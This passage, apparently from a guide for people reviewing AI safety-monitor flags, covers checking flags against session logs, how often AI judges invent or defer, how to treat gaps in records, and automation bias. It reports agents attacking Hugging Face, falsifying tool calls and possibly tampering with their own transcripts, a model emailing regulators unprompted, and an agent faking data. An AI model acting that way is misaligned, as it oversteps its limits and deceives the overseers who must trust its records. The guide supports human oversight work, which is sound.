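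An amendment that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords in March 2026 would have avoided much of the feared delay. It would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required them to be satisfied of its reliability only in other cases. Undisputed phone records, for example, would still have been admissible without a hearing. It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable challenge from a defendant who hasn't seen the system's fault history. In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister to say that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence, and argued that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt (Parallel Parliament reproduces the exchange).

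Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March. Arbuthnot thought the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. The Ministry of Justice had already asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The committee that writes the rules had an item on computer evidence on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). That item belonged to the part on hearsay, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which came into force on 5 October, did not change that part. The presumption therefore appears still to apply. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also postponed action on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

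Before it reports the engineer to management, the invented company can show him the session log, the traffic record and a list of known faults in the logging software, and ask whether anything is wrong. The subpostmasters lacked this chance to check the evidence against them. The engineer may recognise that an upload no reviewer would have questioned came from someone else's session.

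## Checking the monitor's claims against the record

If neither the engineer nor the traffic record reveals a fault in the session log, the reviewer can treat the log as reliable and check the monitor's claims against it.

### Five steps

The monitor's account of the DEPLOY_KEY session contains at least four claims: the agent ran a command, the command sent a key, the key was real, and the host is outside the company. Writing these down separately helps because a reviewer can easily mistake strong evidence of one for evidence of all four.

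1. Find each quotation in the record. Search for the exact text, and note which message contains it, who wrote that message and when. If the search finds nothing, try a shorter piece, since the log may have cut off a long value.
2. Read what comes before and after. Start at the instruction that led to the quoted line and continue to the result. If the quotation contains a variable, find where the variable got its value.
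3. Confirm from tool outputs that the action took place. A command in the log may be only a proposal, so look for its result, the server's answer and the number of bytes sent.
4. Search for evidence against the flag. List the innocent explanations, work out what each would have left in the record, and look for it.
5. Apply the policy text yourself. Describe what happened in plain words, without the monitor's category, and compare this with each part of the rule and its exceptions.

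In the third step, a successful upload command doesn't prove that the server accepted the file, because curl, a common program for sending files, normally reports success even when the server answers with an error. Even if the server rejects a key, it has still received the key.

The fourth step takes longest when the monitor claims that something is missing. The monitor can't quote a passage to show that nobody approved an upload, for example, so the reviewer has to search the whole session and anywhere else the company keeps approvals.

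### Five kinds of error

| Error | How it could arise in the example | Step that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| An invented or altered quotation | The command in the log uses BUILD_ID, but the flag quotes it with DEPLOY_KEY | 1 |
| A true quotation out of context | The agent quoted the command in a warning not to run it | 2 |
| An intention or test read as an act | A person refused the command, or the key was a dummy | 2 and 3 |
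| A summary that omits authorisation | The security team had approved the upload | 4 |
| A correct description under the wrong rule | The agent sent a customer's address, which a different policy covers | 5 |

Invented findings can take a long time to disprove. *ConceptRM* (2026), which deals with AI code review, lists fabricated issues and references to nonexistent things among the typical errors, and notes that senior developers must work hard to refute them.

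The agent may still have misbehaved even if the monitor invented a quotation. The monitor may have detected a real leak but misquoted the command. The reviewer should discard the quotation and check whether anything else in the session supports the flag.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how quotations taken out of context undermined a published result. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and one of them had deliberately been given false information about the destination. An AI judge counted every statement that contradicted the facts. It counted more errors when the agents could read one another's messages, and Rodrigues concluded that the false information was spreading.

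But an agent that writes "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona" is only reporting a mistake. Rodrigues re-scored outputs from a later version of the experiment and withdrew the claim. Teammates who had seen the wrong destination attributed it to another agent or source in 49 of 50 outputs and adopted it in none. Three AI judges labeled the outputs, and no person has validated their labels yet.

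Models can misstate rules, which is a reason to open the policy itself instead of relying on the monitor's paraphrase. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that three older models cited in exam answers. The models had invented or misstated 14.8% of the laws and 66.9% of the precedents. Adding legal text to the prompt helped, but 22.8% of the citations by OpenAI's o3 were still false, down from 30.8%.

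### The example, checked twice

The same evidence packet can come from a harmless test or a real leak. In both versions below, message 41 of the session log contains the command exactly as the monitor quoted it.

| Step | The key is a dummy | The key is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Quotation | Exact, written by the agent | Exact, written by the agent |
| 2. Context | Message 12 asks the agent to test the upload script; message 38 sets DEPLOY_KEY to "dummy-0000" | Message 12 asks the agent to publish the build; message 38 loads DEPLOY_KEY from the company's store of secrets |
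| 3. Tool output | The server received an empty test file and rejected the key | The server accepted the build and returned a receipt |
| 4. Evidence against the flag | The system that issues keys has no such key; a security ticket approves the test and names build-relay | The key is active; build-relay is not an approved supplier; no ticket mentions the upload |
| 5. Policy | The value gives access to nothing, so it is not a credential | A working credential left the company and no exception applies |
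| Decision | Dismiss | Uphold |

In the dummy version, the monitor described the command correctly but mistook a test for a leak and left out the approval. The reviewer should still check that nothing changed DEPLOY_KEY between messages 38 and 41. The agent's claim that the key was a dummy would not be enough, so the reviewer checks with the system that issues keys. The ticket alone would not be enough either, because someone could run an approved test with a working key by mistake.

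In the real version, message 12 doesn't justify the agent's upload. A person did ask for the build to go out, but permission to publish a build doesn't include permission to send a key to an unapproved host. The reviewer should revoke the key as soon as the issuing system shows that it is active, before finishing the other steps. The finding should name the agent's upload as the violation and not accuse the engineer, whose message asked for nothing improper.

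### How often AI critics make things up

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that looks for errors in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code, then rated critiques of it without knowing who or what had written them. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors paid to review the code, who took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

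CriticGPT produced more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the contractors did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include a false one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, the results had fewer false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques but more than those written by people alone. McAleese and colleagues called the rate of such complaints "still quite high" despite their improvements.

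Later results range widely, partly because they count different things. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) reports a low rate of unsupported items. A language model read the code of two software projects and listed what the code did, and human evaluators found that 7 of the 114 items (6.1%) were not in the code. Six of the seven came from one project, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 12%.

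Explanations of security bugs were less reliable. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether C functions contained a use-after-free bug, in which a program uses memory after releasing it. Two security experts then checked the explanations. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside information, such as entries in a public list of vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of these claims were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside information.

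In a larger automated audit, Hu and colleagues found flawed reasoning as often behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones. One model correctly reported a use-after-free bug but blamed the wrong line because it relied on an outdated comment about which function released the memory. A developer who trusted the explanation might have changed that line and left the bug in place. A monitor could also correctly flag that a key had leaked but name the wrong key. The company would then revoke a harmless key while a stranger went on using the leaked one. The reviewer therefore has to check a flag's details before acting on them, even when the flag is correct.

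A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the record it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk with an exact written procedure and planted faults in some of the agent's runs. A small model that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 33 of 100 faultless runs. When the same model was given the full record and told to check each step, it flagged none of the faultless runs and caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check.

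However, it caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply. An even smaller model flagged all 100 clean runs despite seeing every step. Also, 100 clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, which would mean about 3,600 false flags a month at the invented company.

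### Whether a second AI can do the checking

An ordinary program can do some of the checking without AI, such as searching for a quotation, comparing timestamps and finding the result of a command. Hu and colleagues had models state their reasoning in fixed fields, such as which variable changed and at which step, so a program could compare most entries with the code.

They then planted errors to test the checks. The program caught every error in the order of steps and raised false alarms in at most 5% of other cases. GPT-4.1, given the same fields, caught no more than half of these errors, though another language model, Mistral Large, caught them all. But a program can't determine whether an engineer's "go ahead" covers sending a key, so some judgments still need a person or a language model.

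*HalluJudge* (2026) uses a language model to check whether AI-written comments on code have any basis in that code. On projects at the software company Atlassian, it reached an F1 score of 0.85 out of 1, which combines the share of unfounded comments it found with the share of its findings that were right. Its assessments matched developers' preferences 67% of the time. Each check cost about $0.009, so checking all 1,089 monthly flags from the invented company's less accurate monitor would cost about $10.

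Cost is therefore not a major obstacle. But a second AI that receives the flag along with the record may give the flag too much weight, as human reviewers often do.

### Judges swayed by a false note

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four AI judges. Each judge received the full record of an agent's work and could inspect the evidence with tools to run code, query databases, open files or search the web. The agents' tasks included fixing software bugs, reorganising files, changing databases and answering research questions. The researchers used independent checks, such as automated tests, to determine whether the agent had succeeded.

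Each judge assessed about 980 runs three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this but told the judge in one added sentence that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite conclusion from the judge's.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts that the note reversed | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
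| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 75.1% |

The last column includes the wrong verdicts that the note corrected. For Sonnet 4.6, these corrections cancelled out the harm the note did. Opus 4.7 went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate when the note was added.

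The judges often had the right evidence. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same 200 records, wrote that it deferred to the expert, and failed the run. Brown and colleagues used a panel of AI models to classify the harmful reversals. In about 75% of those by Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Sonnet 4.6, the judge reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it.

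Some judges stopped looking too early or invented a reason. One agent had to analyse a database of about 240,000 current salaries but made up a table of 12 instead. Without a note, the judge counted the real records, noticed the substitution and rated the work 25% complete. When a note claimed the work was finished, the judge never looked at the real tables and rated the work 95% complete.

Asking the judges to investigate more would not necessarily help. The two Claude judges were more likely to be swayed by the note on runs they had investigated longer, while the other two judges were less likely to be swayed on such runs. Harder cases may need more investigation, so the extra work probably didn't cause the Claude judges' errors.

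The note's effect depended heavily on its wording. A hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still reversed 11% of correct verdicts, averaged across judges and kinds of task, compared with 31% for the confident expert. In a separate test in which Sonnet 4.6 marked which errors a run contained, telling it in a note that certain errors were present had two to three times the effect of asking it to check for them.

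A heading such as "API key sent to external host" with a confidence of 0.93 is also a claim about the verdict. Notes attributed to another AI judge had a smaller effect than notes attributed to an expert, but the effect was still substantial. A company that forwards the whole evidence packet to a second AI is therefore likely to get more agreement than the record justifies.

### Auditors that trusted false assurances

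In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied language models that look for security flaws with the help of static analysis, which examines code without running it. They took 916 C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether functions were vulnerable, in a total of 16,572 audits.

Liu and Gao built their own analysis tool to control which of its notes were true. Some notes were false assurances about vulnerable functions, for instance that line 12 checked a value when it did not. Others were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it actually had. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the function.

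False assurances did more harm than false alarms. In the main comparison, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then tested seven further models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points, while false alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

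Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, according to an automatic search of its answers that probably missed some objections. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could recognise most of the false assurances but hadn't checked them during the audit.

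These results seem to conflict with those of Brown and colleagues, whose judges gave in to false accusations more often than to false praise on four of the five task sets. The difference may lie in how specific the accusations were, though neither study tested this. Liu and Gao's false alarms pointed to a particular operation, so a model could look there and find the check. In Brown and colleagues' study, the expert said only that some requirements were unmet, so the judge had no particular place to look.

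A second AI could wrongly uphold the DEPLOY_KEY flag because the heading labels it a violation, or wrongly dismiss it because the summary describes build-relay as an approved supplier. The company should therefore check such reassurances as carefully as the accusation.

### Which safeguards helped

| Safeguard | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One line warning that earlier verdicts may be unreliable | Sonnet 4.6 | Correct verdicts reversed: 18% to 5%. Wrong verdicts corrected: 30% to 12% |
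| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | Sonnet 4.6 | Reversed: 18% to 8%. Corrected: 30% to 13% |
| Requiring specific evidence for each requirement | Sonnet 4.6 | Reversed: 18% to 16%. Corrected: 30% to 19% |
| A second pass that overturns unsupported failing verdicts | Sonnet 4.6 | Reversed: 18% to 16%. Corrected: 30% to 29% |
| Presenting assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | Vulnerable functions found: 64% to 82% at first, but 38% to 45% on new functions, which was not significant |
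| Checking each claim in a separate request and showing which ones failed | deepseek-chat | Vulnerable functions found: 54% to 66% |
| The same | qwen-plus | Vulnerable functions found: 78% to 84%, not significant |

*The first four rows come from Brown and colleagues, the others from Liu and Gao.*

The one-line warning worked best against the expert's note and takes no extra work. But Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what the misleading note would look like, so it may well be less effective against other kinds of misleading notes. The warning also removed most of the note's benefits. About a third of the helpful corrections across the four judges had come from a new and decisive check that the note prompted.

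The separate check has better support because Liu and Gao chose it before testing it on 300 new pairs of functions. In an earlier comparison, telling deepseek-chat which claims had failed helped more than silently removing them. However, the method clearly helped only one of the two models.

A company that uses a second AI to check the monitor's claims should give it individual questions and the full record, without the monitor's heading, score or verdict. "Where does DEPLOY_KEY get its value?" is better than "Confirm that the agent leaked a key". The second AI should return passages from the log, so that a program can check them against it and a person can read them.

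A second AI should not dismiss flags on its own. In Liu and Gao's separate check, deepseek-chat also refuted 45% of the true warnings about missing safeguards. If a second AI performed equally well on the invented company's 90 true and 100 false monthly flags, and the company dismissed every flag the AI refuted, about 70 flags would remain and 70% of them would be right, up from 47%. But the company would have dismissed about 40 of its 90 true flags.

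Deepseek-chat confirmed 31% of the true warnings and 6% of the false ones, and left the rest undecided. At those rates, the second AI would confirm about 34 of the company's flags, of which 28 would be right. Reviewers could open the confirmed flags first and still check the others.

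## Deciding when part of the record is missing

A reviewer can follow these steps only if the record contains the information needed for each one. When something is missing, the reviewer should first find out why.

### Five reasons for a gap

| Reason | In the example | Can anyone still get the missing part? |
|---|---|---|
| Never logged | A script that the agent launched sent the file, and the log covers only the launch | Not from this log, but perhaps from the traffic record |
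| Cut to fit the monitor's input | The monitor read the part of the session with the upload but not the part with the engineer's approval | Yes, from the full session log |
| Withheld for privacy | The export redacts what the engineer typed | Yes, if someone with the authority releases it |
| Deleted | The agent or a routine clean-up removed the end of the session | Only from a backup or a copy that someone else holds |
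| Impossible to observe | A stranger may have copied the key after it reached build-relay | No |

Most of these problems came up in an investigation of OpenAI's agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skills found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

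According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts they received had no times for individual actions, and some broke off early. Resets of the containers (the isolated environments where the agents ran) had erased some recent activity. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

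The investigators filled one of these gaps themselves. Agents sometimes saw the time, for example in a web server's response, and the investigators used these known times to estimate when the events in between happened. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but one estimate was off by about nine hours where known times were sparse. Such estimates are good enough to show when the attack grew, but in a sparse stretch they couldn't show whether an approval came before an upload.

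### When a gap is evidence

A gap counts against the accused only if it is more likely when the flag is right than when it is wrong. The calculation is the same as for any other evidence:

odds after noticing the gap = odds before × (chance of the gap if the flag is right ÷ chance of the gap if it is wrong)

The invented company gets 190 flags a month, of which 90 are true and about 100 false. In some of the flagged sessions, the log contains the upload command but not its result. In this example, there are three possible causes. An outage loses the result in 5% of all sessions. A person refuses the command in 30% of the false flags and in 3% of the true ones, where the agent leaked the key by another route. Something deletes the result from the log in 20% of the true flags and, because of routine clean-ups, in 2% of the false ones.

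| Why the result is missing | True flags | False flags | Chance that the flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage lost it | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| A person refused the command | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Something deleted the entry | 18 | 2 | 90% |
| Reason unknown | 25.2 | 37 | 41% |

A reviewer who knows only that the result is missing should lower the estimate slightly, from 47% to 41%. Learning why it is missing can move the estimate to 8% or 90%, so the reviewer should look for the reason before drawing any conclusion from its absence.

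The missing entry counts against the agent only because clean-ups rarely delete such entries when the agent has done nothing wrong. If clean-ups deleted the entry in 10% of false flags, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2 and the chance that the flag is right would be 64%, below the 80% threshold for suspending the agent. The company therefore needs to know how often clean-ups delete these entries when the agent has done nothing wrong, and it can find out by checking a sample of unflagged sessions for the same gap.

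Gaps that follow from a fixed rule are usually neutral evidence. If the export redacts every prompt, the redaction appears in guilty and innocent sessions alike, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A length limit is also neutral if violating commands are no longer than innocent ones. A gap can be evidence of guilt when the person under suspicion chooses what to hand over, because a guilty person has an extra reason to withhold records. But an engineer may also refuse to release a chat because it contains a customer's data.

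Gaps that look accidental can be a sign of misconduct. Wijk and colleagues saw weak circumstantial evidence that some of the container resets in the OpenAI case resulted from agents breaking out of their containers and tampering with their own transcripts. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first falsified a tool call, probably because the attempt crashed its run. A transcript that breaks off may therefore be slightly more suspicious than a complete one, though the investigators don't estimate by how much.

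A missing trace is informative only if the event would probably have left one. Some agents wanted to delete the evidence that they had obtained answers illegitimately, and an agent that fully succeeded might have left nothing to find. The investigators thought it unlikely that any agent had done this by 13 July, though they say they can't rule it out. They had found many failed attempts and small experiments but no intermediate cases, which they would have expected to see before any agent erased everything. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for an agent that worked alone and succeeded on its first try.

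### Measuring how much is missing

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how complete this set was, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated this check with more messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

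OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to a specific action and six more to an agent in the combined set, but could not place the last one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board, after allowing for transcripts that were cut short or had lost activity in a reset.

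Missing records matter most for claims that something did not happen. If the first set had been a random 30% of the activity, there would have been a 70% chance of missing something that one agent did once, and a 34% chance of missing every instance of something that happened three times. With 90% of the activity, these chances fall to 10% and 0.1%. Claims that something did happen are much safer. A genuine transcript of an agent attacking Hugging Face proves that the agent did so, no matter how many other transcripts are missing.

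The investigators learned of the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, when they had the larger set. They eventually counted at least 96 cases. An earlier search for deception had also missed the falsification, so the smaller set was not the only reason for the delay.

They also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to read the transcripts. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. A passage that nobody has reliably read is missing from the review even if it is in the record.

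The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation: complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of their training data. The investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the main model, and its training was out of scope. They could therefore describe the agents' actions and written reasoning, but not how training had produced the behaviour, and they limited their findings accordingly.

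The invented company can use the same method on a smaller scale. It can draw 100 uploads at random from the traffic record and look for each one in the session logs. If it finds all 100, the share of uploads missing from the logs could still be as high as 3.6%.

### Hearing only one side

Even a reviewer who knows that something is missing may not allow for it enough. An evidence packet is one-sided because the monitor has selected the lines that support the flag.

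Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read the arguments of both parties. Some participants read both parties' arguments too, while others read only one party's. The experimenters repeatedly told the second group that the jurors had heard both sides. They also made the missing arguments easy to guess by having both parties argue only from facts in the summary.

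Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. A narrower range means more confidence.

| | Heard only the plaintiff | Heard only the defendant | Heard both | Width of range, one side | Width of range, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments, 137 students, six cases | 12.3 votes | 9.5 votes | 11.3 votes | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Arguments on video, 203 students, two cases | 12.6 votes | 7.7 votes | 9.9 votes | 7.9 | 8.6 |

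*Average predicted votes for the plaintiff, out of 20.*

In both experiments, people favoured the side they had heard, and did so more strongly when actors delivered the arguments on video. People who had heard only one side were also slightly more confident, by less than one vote, but no more accurate. They should have been less confident, since they had heard only half of the case. Brenner and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the consistency of one party's arguments, since people are more confident in a story that doesn't contradict itself.

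The bias was largest when the two sides' arguments were about equally persuasive. A one-sided packet may therefore mislead reviewers most when a flag's probability is near 50%, as with the company's 47%.

In a further experiment with 149 students, half first answered a single question about whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The gap between those who had read the plaintiff's case and those who had read the defendant's was 7.1 votes without the question and 2.7 with it. On average, participants rated the missing side as only slightly weaker, so apparently they had not considered it before being asked, rather than assumed it was weak.

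No direct replication appears to have been published, and predicting how students will vote differs from deciding whether an agent leaked a key. A monitor may also leave out facts, such as a security ticket, that are harder for a reviewer to guess than a lawyer's argument. But the remedy takes a few seconds. Before deciding on the DEPLOY_KEY flag, the reviewer can write down what the missing messages might contain and whether they would be more likely to weaken or strengthen the case.

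### AI-writing detectors

Sometimes a reviewer has no further records to check. A university that uses software to detect AI writing receives a score for each essay, often with the suspicious passages highlighted. A reviewer can read those passages, but the highlighting shows only which sentences contributed to the score, and the essay contains no record of how the student wrote it.

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents summarised in Y94's *University wrongly accused students of AI cheating using flawed AI detection software* (2025). The university used Turnitin's AI detector, although Turnitin had warned that it might be inaccurate and that universities shouldn't penalise a student on its output alone.

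NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* reports that the university's case rested on a single AI-generated report highlighting problematic text, and that students had to prove their innocence. They learned of the accusations at the end of the semester, which left them little time to respond. Madeleine, a nursing student, was applying for graduate jobs when she was accused. The investigation took six months, and her transcript read "results withheld" throughout.

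*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that many of the accused students had done nothing wrong. The university's deputy vice-chancellor said the figures were substantially overstated and that about a quarter of all referrals were dismissed. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025.

A quarter of the accusations were dismissed, but the other three-quarters were not necessarily correct. If students could escape a finding only by proving their innocence, some innocent students will have failed, and the university will have counted them as guilty. The dismissal rate measures how many students could produce convincing evidence, much as Michigan's reversal rates measured how many findings the state could support.

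The invented company can estimate its monitor's precision by checking 200 flags against the session logs, but a university has no equivalent log. It could run the detector on essays that students wrote under supervision and count the false alarms, although essays written at home may differ from these. It can't use the detector's own totals as the base rate, because that would mean judging the detector by its own results. This rules out the figure in UTS's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026), which reports Turnitin's announcement that 53.6% of the Australian submissions it had processed between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI.

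Even a correct score often wouldn't settle the case. UTS says it is a big challenge to distinguish students who use AI for help from those who use it instead of learning, and a percentage of AI text doesn't show which a student did.

A reviewer can still look for evidence of how the student worked, such as earlier drafts, notes and the document's version history, or ask the student to explain the argument in person. Missing drafts are weak evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a student cheated, and that 40% of cheating students have no drafts compared with 20% of honest ones. Missing drafts are then twice as likely if the student cheated, which raises the chance of cheating only to 46%. A university that treated missing drafts as proof would repeat the mistake of Robodebt, which treated a missing payslip as evidence of a debt.

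### When the monitor acts on what it has seen

A gap in the record is riskier if the monitor can act on its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes a pre-release test in which the model worked as an assistant at a simulated pharmaceutical company. It had been instructed to act boldly and follow its conscience. When it came across evidence that managers were planning to falsify safety data from a drug trial, it emailed two US government offices, with copies to the financial regulator and a news organisation, before the simulated user could intervene.

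Anthropic wrote that whistleblowing by Claude Opus 4 might be appropriate in principle, but could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information and encouraged it to take initiative. In a separate check of 414 test conversations, a classifier found 58 in which Opus 4 took surprising high-impact actions without a direct request, compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. Not all of these actions were reports of wrongdoing.

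In the test, the fraud was part of the scenario. At a real company, the lawyers might have rejected the plan in a reply to the same memo, kept in a mailbox the model could not open. The model would then have reported a plan the company had already abandoned, and its email would have gone out before anyone had a chance to look for the reply.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invented facts slightly more often. A reviewer reading a confident report can't tell whether the model saw the whole file or guessed at the rest. A company should therefore have its monitor list what it did not receive, and let a person decide whether to report anyone outside the company.

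### What the reviewer can do

Suppose the session log breaks off for no known reason just after the command with DEPLOY_KEY, and the flag still has a 47% chance of being right.

The reviewer can try to obtain the missing part, perhaps from a backup or from whoever operates build-relay. With the values used earlier, a perfect answer is worth 2.35 hours on average if the company is considering suspension and 23.5 hours if it is considering a report to the police. Spending three hours to get the log would therefore be worthwhile only in the second case.

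Asking the engineer who started the session may take only minutes. The reviewer should say which part of the log is missing and ask open questions, such as what the session was for and where else it might have left a trace. A question like "Why did your agent leak a key?" assumes that the leak happened. A good reply points to something the reviewer can open, such as a ticket or a receipt. Failing to remember the session should count against the engineer only if an innocent engineer would normally remember it, which is unlikely for one of many routine sessions.

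If neither attempt succeeds, the reviewer can limit the finding to what the remaining record supports. The agent issued a command that would send DEPLOY_KEY to build-relay, but the log doesn't show whether the command ran. That is enough reason to revoke the key, but not enough evidence to report that the agent leaked a credential.

The company can also block uploads to build-relay, but the block should last for a fixed time rather than until the case is settled, because the missing log may never be found.

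Finally, the reviewer can record the case as unresolved and note what is missing, why, and what would settle it. An unresolved case has not been dismissed, and it does not count against the agent or the engineer. Three unresolved flags against the same agent don't justify a finding if all three lack the same part of the log, because a single logging fault could explain them all. The company should count unresolved cases by the reason for the gap. If 40 of its 190 monthly flags stay open because the log is missing the results of commands, repairing the log will settle more of them than hiring another reviewer.

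## How a flag changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer with a complete record can still decide wrongly, because people read a record differently once they know what a monitor concluded about it. Automation bias is the tendency to give a system's output too much weight. It can lead to a commission error, in which the reviewer follows the system's wrong advice, for instance by upholding a false flag.

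There are three routes to a commission error. In the harmless version of the DEPLOY_KEY case, message 38 of the session log sets the variable to "dummy-0000", which refutes the flag. A reviewer could still uphold it in any of these ways:

| Route | What the reviewer does in the example |
|---|---|
| Not checking | Upholds the flag without opening message 38 |
| Discounting the contradiction | Reads that the key is a dummy but assumes that the monitor must be right |
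| Looking without taking it in | Scrolls through message 38 but doesn't register the value |

If the company logs which messages reviewers open, it can identify a reviewer who didn't check, but it can't tell from the log whether a reviewer who opened message 38 weighed it carefully, discounted it, or looked at it without taking it in.

### A false diagnosis in a simulated spacecraft

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments on these routes. In the first, 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but valves could leak or jam and sensors could fail. When an alarm came on, the student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and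 click on an icon whenever it appeared.

Each student worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen had no help. In the middle three blocks, the other 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. For some, it also recommended what to do, or did it once they had confirmed the diagnosis. To check a diagnosis, students clicked on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults, but the hardest ones also required a test intervention. All the students had passed a written test on the faults. The experimenters had told those with the aid that it was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

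The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a false diagnosis. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) followed the false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without the aid identified the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the data needed to refute it, and the other seven had checked incompletely. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had kept clicking through the gauges as instructed but had stopped paying attention to them.

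The aid still improved accuracy overall. In the middle blocks, students without it ordered the right repair on the first try for about 91% of faults, while students with it did so almost every time the diagnosis was correct. Counting the false diagnosis, students with the aid were right about 98% of the time. A monitor can therefore make reviewers more accurate on average but much less accurate on the cases it gets wrong.

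### How often people took each route

The second experiment tested whether people really look at information without taking it in. It used 88 new students and the version of the aid that carried out repairs. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that students had to pass a 45-minute practical test without the aid to take part.

For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a false one. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected this last diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked the student which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown.

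Eleven of the 88 students followed the false diagnosis:

| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary data | 6 |
| Had opened all of it but could not report it correctly | 4 |
| Had opened all of it, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

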